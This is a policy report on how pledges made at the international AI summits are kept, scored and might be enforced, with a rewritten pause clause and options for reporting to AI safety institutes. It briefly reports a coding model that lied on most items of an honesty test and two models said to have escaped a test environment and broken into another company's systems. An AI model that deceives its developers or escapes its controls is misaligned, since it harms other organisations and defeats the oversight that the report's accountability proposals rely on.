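# Proposed accountability mechanisms for commitments made at international AI summits

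## What companies promised at the AI summits and what happened when the promises fell due

The AI summits are international meetings where governments and the companies that build the most capable AI models discuss the technology's risks and uses. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. France hosted the next in Paris in February 2025. India followed in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, according to PTI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reported. The series has no secretariat, or permanent staff, to keep records and follow up between meetings.

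Companies have used the summits to make voluntary pledges about safety. On the opening day of the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), and four more joined later. In Delhi, companies announced a further set, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. No summit has set a penalty for breaking a pledge, and proposals for changing that range from tighter wording to removing a company from the list of signatories.

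### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, groups eight numbered clauses under three outcomes. The only promise with a deadline, which appears before the clauses, is that each company will publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". A safety framework explains how a company assesses severe risks, which risks it would not accept, and what it does when a model poses them.

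The UK government's press release for the launch, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), described the same promise but required companies to publish frameworks only "where they have not done so already". Some companies had already published one, and the first dates from September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research nonprofit that came up with the idea of such frameworks. The Seoul deadline therefore gave these early publishers no new duty to publish.

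The first outcome is about managing risk. In clause I, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In clause II, they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to give specific examples. A note at the end of the text gives a test for this clause: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." In clause III, they promised to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security around unreleased model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it). In clause V, they promised to keep investing in all of this work.

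Clause IV is the strongest of the eight. Companies agreed to set out in advance what they would do if a model's risks met or exceeded a threshold, and to continue developing and deploying the model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below it. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The clause makes no exception for commercial loss or competitors' actions. However, each company sets its own threshold, measures its own model and decides whether its safeguards suffice.

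The second outcome, on accountability, has only one clause, clause VI. In it, companies promised to adhere to the first five clauses, including by "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks". Because these frameworks are internal, a company answers only to itself under this clause.

Under the third outcome, on transparency, companies promised in clause VII to report publicly on how they carry out the earlier clauses. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as their home government, again "as appropriate". In clause VIII they agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they follow them,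 so a company could meet the wording of the clause by stating that no outsiders take part.

The drafting is loose in other places too. "As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight clauses, none of which specifies who decides what is appropriate. The preamble also lets the companies' approaches "evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes and their reasons in public updates. This is sensible for a young science, but it also allows a signatory to weaken its framework, announce the change, and claim to have stayed within the text.

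At the launch, the UK government quoted Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher and Turing Prize winner, who welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that a voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". It also quoted Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". The organisers of the Paris summit later left company follow-up out of the programme, so nonprofits did the judging instead.

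### How many companies delivered

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors technology companies, took 10 February 2025 as the due date and graded all 16 original signatories. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the best grade, a B-. The group credited several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing the right dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. It criticized every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, for setting vague risk thresholds that left too much out.

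METR checks only whether a company has published a framework, and its results are more favourable. Its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories have published one. Ten of these were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. Six signatories have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI. METR also excludes IBM, which has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. An earlier version of the list had 11 companies, without Nvidia and with xAI's document marked as a draft. The December 2025 survey confirms the count of 12 and appears to be the latest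 to cover every signatory.

The Midas Project judged in February 2025 that ten of the original 16 companies had fallen short, while METR lists ten of the same 16 as having published a framework. Meta and xAI are in both groups because they have published frameworks but, in The Midas Project's view, missed some component of the promise. The phrase "compliance with Seoul" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which test they mean.

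Publishing a safety framework is the simplest commitment to check, and some of the failures to do so are hard to excuse. The UK government's launch release includes a statement attributed to Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, that ends with the hope of discussing "our safety framework" with other companies at the summit in France. Inflection AI is one of the six companies with no framework on METR's list.

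Publication is also a low standard, because a framework can omit what the clauses describe. In its December 2025 survey, METR recorded which elements each of the 12 published frameworks contains. Three of those elements correspond closely to clauses II and IV.

| Element | Seoul clause | Frameworks that contain it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | II | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
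| Conditions for halting deployment | IV | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | IV | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only six of the 20 signatories have all three elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This count is a slightly strict measure of compliance, because the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, such as estimates of risk, so a framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily breach clause II. It is also lenient in one respect, because METR records that an element is present but does not grade it.

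*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades 12 frameworks that developers published after the Seoul summit. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the current median, so companies could improve their frameworks without any new science. The assessment also found a more direct problem for accountability: the commitments are so vague that an outsider has trouble predicting what a company will decide, or determining afterwards whether it kept its word.

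The most recent evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and based on material collected up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies. Of the seven companies that are Seoul signatories, five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had still published none almost 16 months after the deadline.

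The index also allows a rough comparison between companies that signed the Seoul commitments and companies that did not. For their safety frameworks, Z.ai (a signatory) and Alibaba Cloud (a non-signatory) both received a D-, while Mistral (a signatory) and DeepSeek (a non-signatory) both received an F. Four companies are too few to prove much, but among those without a framework, signatories received no better grades than non-signatories. One reviewer dismissed the pledges that such companies had signed as "generic and used only as a reference".

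### The retreat from the promise to stop

Clause IV has fared worse than the promise to publish. In February 2026, the month of the Delhi summit, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework whose first version dates from September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Anthropic had previously committed to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new policy replaced that commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Under version 3.2, issued in April 2026, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of its rivals. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly agree, in addition to the chief executive and the officer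 in charge of the policy.

Anthropic was not the first company to add such conditions. The institute's reviewers found similar ones in OpenAI's framework, whose current version dates from April 2025. It allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases if OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. The reviewers also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. These four companies are among the six whose frameworks had contained every element in the table. The index does not cover the other two, Microsoft and G42.

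A serious argument for such conditions is that if one careful developer stops and the others do not, the dangerous capability still arrives, perhaps a few months later and from a company with weaker safeguards. The careful developer has then given up its influence for little gain in safety. Against this, one of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". If every company's restraint depends on everyone else's, the least careful company sets the level for all. Both arguments seem right to a degree, and both imply that a conditional promise works only if somebody can establish what the competitors are doing. The Seoul commitments make nobody responsible for doing so.

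The companies' later statements in favour of a collective pause have the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in the first half of 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. In July, the institute summarised these statements as depending on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The companies did not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

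On a strict reading, the four companies broke the Seoul commitments. Clause IV has no exception for competitors, so a company that reserves the right to continue because others are continuing has given up what it promised there. On a lenient reading, the companies complied, because the preamble lets approaches evolve and they published their new frameworks. The strict reading seems better, because a promise "not to develop or deploy" means little if a company can revise it whenever it starts to restrict what the company does. But no person or body has the authority to decide which reading is correct.

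### Four parts of accountability, and which of them Seoul contains

An accountability mechanism for a pledge has four parts: a standard that specifies what the company promised, a report on what it has done, someone to judge the report, and a consequence if the company has broken its promise.

The Seoul text sets a fixed standard for only some of its commitments. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by the Paris summit, which is why The Midas Project and METR could count the companies that did. For thresholds and safeguards, each signatory writes its own standard and may change it. METR lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 3.0 onwards, all issued since February 2026, so an assessor must choose which version to apply before judging whether Anthropic kept its word.

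Clause VII requires companies to report but sets no date or format and names no recipient. Much of what outsiders know about implementation comes from a Future of Life Institute questionnaire. Anthropic replied that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework were fully implemented. The institute's index gives Meta the same status and lists implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify such claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

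No recognised body judges whether companies have kept their commitments. Clause VI keeps oversight inside the company, and clause VIII lets the company decide whether to involve outsiders. The nonprofits that stepped in chose their own tests, worked mostly from published material and had no mandate from any summit, so their verdicts are easy to dismiss. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, since their customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair objection to a grade, but it does not explain Mistral's missing framework, because Mistral agreed to the Seoul text, which has no exemption for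 open models. A recognised judge could have asked Mistral why the framework was missing and expected an answer.

The Seoul commitments set no consequences for companies that break them, and the consequences now emerging come from legislatures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, contains a similar duty. In the European Union, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice commit to writing such frameworks, and they can use the code to demonstrate compliance with binding obligations under the AI Act. These duties apply to developers because of their size or the market they serve, whether or not they made any promise in Seoul.

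The summit series' official record of who promised what is a UK government web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to its update log, the page has changed only once since publication, when the government added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the frameworks were due.

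## Writing a pledge with a deadline and a test of whether it was kept

Accountability for a pledge has to start with its wording. If a pledge does not make clear what counts as keeping it, companies cannot report on it, reviewers will each apply their own test, and any penalty will look arbitrary. Drafters can also change the wording fairly easily before companies sign, whereas afterwards every signatory has to agree again. An earlier set of pledges was vague in much the same way as the Seoul commitments, and it gives some idea of the problems that result.

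### Scoring the 2023 White House pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies. The White House text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers had to write their own. They broke the commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, and gave a company one point or none for each. A company earned the point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

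Even the excerpts needed interpreting. One commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", which is vague. The researchers decided that a company should identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Two members of the research team independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement and attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. The figure seems less impressive given that two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements by discussion. That is fine for research, but a company facing a penalty would stress that the two scorers had initially disagreed in almost a quarter of cases.

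The scores are a record of what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024 and say little about how the same companies would rank now. The average was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, and Apple came last with 13.3. Securing model weights was the weakest commitment, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven companies on zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9 per cent. The difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in one count and full marks in the other.)

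A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good security reasons for saying little about how it guards its weights. So readers cannot tell from the 17 per cent which companies broke the promise and which kept it without publishing evidence. The highest average, 92.2 per cent for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and got the points for having nothing to mark.

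Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from this. A commitment should state its goal and the evidence that would show completion. It should target particular companies or one layer of the supply chain, as in the 2024 White House pledges on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties. The public should also be able to verify it, for instance through a report six months after signing in which each company explains what it did for each commitment. Such a report should also help show whether a company changed anything because of the pledge, which is harder to establish than whether it kept the pledge and arguably more important.

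### Rewriting the promise to stop

A checkable pledge needs to state who will act, what they will deliver, by what date, what evidence they will show and who will judge it. The White House study supports the first four requirements fairly directly, but it names no judge other than the public.

In Clause IV of the Seoul commitments, companies promise to stop when safeguards cannot keep risk below their thresholds. The clause is a demanding test for this scheme because so much depends on it. The middle column below follows AGORA's copy of the text. The right-hand column is a reconstruction from the study's recommendations. No government or company has proposed this version, and its numbers of days are placeholders.

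| Field | Clause IV | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "Organisations", for their frontier models | Each signatory, for every new general-purpose or coding model that it releases or puts to work internally |
| What they deliver | "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model reaches a threshold | A public statement listing every threshold in the company's safety framework, whether the model has reached it, and which safeguards the framework then requires. If a safeguard is missing, the company stops, whatever its competitors do |
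| By what date | None | 14 days before external release or company-wide internal use; for a model still in training, 14 days after a test shows that it has reached a threshold |
| What evidence they show | Left to the general promise of transparency in clause VII | The result of each test and proof that each safeguard is running. The judge sees whatever the company withholds from the public |
| Who judges | The company, which may continue "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough | A named outside assessor, who publishes a finding of kept, broken or unclear, with reasons, before the model goes out |

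The clause also needs a rule about which version of a company's framework applies, since companies revise their frameworks often. One workable rule is to use the version in force 30 days before the statement and have the assessor settle any doubt about its meaning. The assessor could be a safety institute, a panel of other signatories or an audit firm.

The first field is broad because the meaning of "frontier" is open to dispute. The Seoul text applies the word to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders can say that the pledge doesn't apply to it. The White House had a similar problem in 2023. Its July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and in September it switched to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Covering every new model adds some paperwork, though the statement for a weak model would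 be short.

This wording would have settled several disputes about the Seoul commitments. Mistral AI and the other signatories without a safety framework could not have produced the statement, so each new release would have been a breach on a specific date. The wording would also settle whether a company may carry on because its rivals do. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks now make allowances for rivals, would have to remove those provisions or refuse to sign, and some companies might well refuse.

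Other disputes would remain. A company could fully comply while setting thresholds so high that no model will reach them for years, or while using a test that misses the danger. Outsiders would also find it hard to discover that a company had skipped the statement for a model it never released.

An episode at xAI suggests that putting a number in the threshold helps less than one might hope. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher, The Midas Project, 2026) describes a rule in xAI's August 2025 framework against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. The rewritten first field would have ruled out that defence, but it would not have affected a later model,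 Grok 4.1 Thinking, which met the rule with a score of 49 per cent. Whether anyone should be comfortable with a model that lies about half the time remains an open question.

### Choosing the deadline

The rewritten clause sets its deadline by a trigger, while Seoul's only deadline was the next summit. A drafter could also choose a fixed calendar date or a recurring one. These four kinds of deadline differ most when something goes wrong with the schedule.

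| Deadline | If a company joins late | If the host postpones the summit |
|---|---|---|
| The next summit | It may have only days to comply, or claim that it has until the summit after | The deadline moves too |
| A fixed calendar date | It may already be in breach when it signs, unless the text allows extra time | No effect |
| A trigger, such as the release of a model | The pledge binds it from its next release | No effect |
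| A recurring date | It reports in the next round | No effect |

A summit deadline is appealing because ministers and journalists are in one place, and a company with nothing to show risks some embarrassment. But the Seoul text named a summit without giving a date, so The Midas Project had to choose one. The text also did not specify whether companies that joined in the last days before the summit had the same deadline as everyone else. Tying the deadline to a summit also gives the host control over it, perhaps unintentionally, and cancelling the meeting would remove the deadline.

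A calendar date avoids these problems and can give reviewers time to read the frameworks. If frameworks were due on 1 May 2027, reviewers would have seven weeks before the Geneva summit opens. Companies that join late need a separate deadline, and the six months from signature that Wang and colleagues suggest would work. In their study, Apple scored 13.3 per cent, but it had signed in July 2024 and the researchers stopped collecting evidence that December, before a six-month report would have been due. The other 15 companies had had at least 15 months.

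With a trigger, information arrives when the risk does, but somebody has to decide whether the trigger has occurred. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along, which is plausible, though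 Google has not confirmed it in her account. Either way, "material increase" was a poor trigger. The public release of any new or updated model would be a better one, because outsiders can see it happen.

Reports due on a recurring date cover what happens between releases, such as a company quietly weakening its framework. But these reports can become boilerplate, and an annual one could arrive eleven months after the model it concerns. A pledge should probably combine a calendar date for the first framework, a trigger for each model and a recurring date for updates. People would then discuss the results at the summit, and delaying the summit would only reduce publicity.

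### When the company writes its own standard

The rewritten clause leaves a gap because it holds a company to a safety framework that the company itself writes. Gallagher objects that AI companies grade their own work and also write the grading standards, which she considers largely inadequate. Her most instructive example is OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, one step below the top level, "Critical". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists the risks at each level in one column and the safeguards in another. For a High rating in cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column includes the possibility that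 a model with strong hacking skills might escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its own framework required, violating its duty under California's Senate Bill 53 to follow that framework. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies the model's release, OpenAI had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did, but acknowledged that it lacked a robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

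In the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported the exchange that followed. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

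The critics have the better case on the wording, because the column that lists the duties contains no exception for models without autonomy. But OpenAI's reading has some basis. The only reason given in that row of the table for worrying about misalignment is its combination with autonomy, and a separate entry on long-range autonomy can support either side, so a neutral reader might have hesitated. The procedure is hard to defend, because OpenAI interpreted its own rule in its own favour, in a document it published with the model.

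Under the rewritten clause, the April 2025 framework would have applied, a clarification issued on release day would not have counted, and an outsider would have decided what the wording meant before the model was released. If the outsider had agreed with OpenAI, someone would still have had to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy, and there was no good test for that. The finding might then have been "unclear", so a drafter needs to decide in advance what happens in that case. Treating an untestable threshold as reached is the cautious choice, but it would delay some harmless models.

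A similar argument arose in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several experts, the models seemed to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading but conceded that this phrase left room for dispute. OpenAI did not directly say whether the models had reached Critical and promised a technical report.

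In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. It also announced that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it promised changes to the framework. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The bodies that may review or oversee those decisions are OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. These restraints delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, but the company still decides what its promises mean.

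An outside judge would not fix a weak standard either. Before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it and kept its fuller safety policy voluntary. Gallagher expects an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance with the less detailed document, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. She points to accounting as an alternative. In the United States, an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, so companies do not draft the rules for their own audits. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a comparable system for AI, in which governments would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for reaching them. No such institution exists yet, but in the meantime a summit text could at least list the risks every framework must cover and the minimum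 safeguards for each.

### The case for leaving pledges loose

The Seoul text justifies its flexibility by citing "the evolving state of the science", and OpenAI calls its framework a "living document". This reasoning has some merit, because OpenAI still had no robust test for long-range autonomy almost two years after the Seoul text was drafted in May 2024. If the drafters had fixed such a test then, they would have had to invent one. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks the lack of prescribed contents for frameworks may be a strength of California's law, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Wang and colleagues want tighter commitments, but accept that voluntary ones let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk.

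Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, makes a less familiar argument. He says that a strict rule that halts a company's work when a model crosses a line creates "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, if the measurement is a matter of judgement and a lot of money depends on it, a stricter rule may simply lead to measurements that suit the company. This seems a stronger reason for caution than the pace of change, because it would apply even if the science stopped advancing. But it is at least as much an argument against letting the company do the measuring as against strict rules.

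The unsettled science mostly affects a pledge's threshold levels and the tests for them, so it is no reason to leave out the date, the covered models or the name of the judge. A firm pledge could also let a company revise its thresholds whenever it learned something, provided that it published its reasons and applied the change only to later models. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have corrected its table in December 2025 and released GPT-5.3-Codex in February on the new terms. Its critics could have objected to the change while there was still time to affect the decision.

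For now, companies should probably keep the right to set their own numbers, but a drafter could give that right an expiry date. By then, signatories would either adopt a common test for each risk or publish their reasons for thinking no existing test is good enough.

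## Reporting to AI safety institutes

Someone has to collect the evidence that companies owe under a pledge, even when the pledge is precisely worded. So far nonprofits have done this, mostly by reading what companies choose to publish. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, could also receive information that companies don't publish. Clause VII of the Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, already lists "home governments or appointed body" among the trusted actors who should receive such details.

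Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme for signatories to report regularly to the institutes. Two papers written just before the Paris summit come closest, though neither includes a proposal for companies to report to an institute. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, wanted companies to update summit attendees on their safety frameworks and the institutes' international network to report more regularly on its own findings. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, recommended meetings between summits to track progress on earlier commitments, and regular contact with the network.

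Companies have done something similar once, at a conference held by the UK's institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI in November 2024. Dennis and colleagues describe how companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks there. But a conference leaves no standard record that outsiders can compare from year to year. The procedure below is therefore a reconstruction, based mainly on a scheme that has collected company reports since 2025.

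### The OECD's reporting framework

In 2023 the G7, a group of large advanced economies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code, which came out of talks called the Hiroshima AI Process, lists 11 actions, such as assessing risks and reporting publicly. The G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor who applies the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

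The current form, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, keeps the first version's seven sections but has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups, instead of 39. Companies tick boxes and then explain their answers. Some questions draw directly on summit pledges. Question 1A asks how a company sets the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable", and its footnote cites the Seoul commitments. A company without formal thresholds may describe how it makes decisions instead. Question 2 asks whether any institute in the international network took part in testing, and it has a box for evaluation in under-represented languages. That box and Question 20, on publishing statistics about how people use AI, both come from the New Delhi commitments. However, the form omits the most important promise in the Seoul text, because no question asks whether a model has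 reached a threshold or whether the company stopped work when one did.

By the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list held 60 reports. The first round produced 25, all dated 2025, and the current round produced 35, published in October and November 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both rounds, and Cohere filed only in the second. Google filed in the first round, according to OECD (2025). Most of the others, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, do not build frontier models.

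Neither Meta nor xAI appears by name in either round of reporting. According to OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral AI, pledged in May 2026 to report under the new version. Six months later, the list had no report under Mistral's name, and the only one under Amazon's dated from October 2025. A voluntary reporting scheme can therefore produce its own pledges that companies do not keep on time.

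The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to attest that its report is accurate, answer every question and file at least once every 12 months. OECD staff confirm that the company comes from an eligible country, that no answer is blank and that the links work. They may privately ask for supporting information, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD may remove a company from its page of participants for missing the yearly report, ignoring a request for more information, or acting in a way that does not match its report. Since the staff do not look for such mismatches, they would have to learn of them from somebody else.

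The lack of checking affects what companies write. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is based on a reading of the first 24 reports, a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on models. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies rarely gave figures and often did not separate what they already do from what they plan. Some large developers, which could have said the most, mainly pointed to documents they had already published.

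Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this to the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation does something. They recommend that reports show which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what result. Version 2.0 should make comparison easier because companies now choose from the same set of answers, but it has no field for recording an independent audit of those answers. Companies may also resist comparison. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking or scoring the reports, participants objected.

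Still, the OECD has persuaded several leading developers to complete a long, standard public form, though no law requires them to. An institute could start from that form and add the missing questions about thresholds.

### What the institutes can demand

Governments set up the institutes to test models and advance the science of testing. Most of the institutes have no authority over companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the government's technology department. It has no statutory power to demand reports, and companies give it access by agreement.

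The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and cannot require developers to report to it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework for voluntary testing and stated that this did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would make reviews compulsory, but developers would submit their models and safety information to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, rather than to CAISSI.

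CAISSI may also struggle to take on new work. According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a second-hand account on a news aggregator, it has stopped publishing its safety assessments, has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, much less than its British counterpart. According to the same account, its staff report informally to a White House office.

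The EU AI Office is the exception because it is part of the European Commission. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require providers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and information, and it can fine those that refuse. But it may use this power only to check compliance with the Act, so it could not order a company to report on a summit pledge, even though much of the content would overlap with what it can request under the Act.

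The institutes' network first met in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They had just completed their first guidance on best practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, running them and making the results comparable. The network has no power over companies and no role in monitoring pledges.

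| Body | Can it compel a report on a summit pledge? | Seoul signatories with headquarters in its territory |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | 0 of 20 |
| US centre (CAISSI) | No | 11 of 20 |
| EU AI Office | No, but it can demand information under the AI Act | 1 of 20 |
| International network | No | 15 of 20, across all members |

The Seoul commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. If every signatory reported to its home institute, the US institute, CAISI, would receive more than half of the reports and the UK institute would receive none. Mistral AI would report in France or to the EU, Cohere in Canada, and Naver and Samsung in South Korea. The remaining five signatories, two from the United Arab Emirates and three from China, have no home institute in the international network of AI safety institutes, so a reporting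 procedure cannot rely on home institutes alone.

### What a signatory would file, and where

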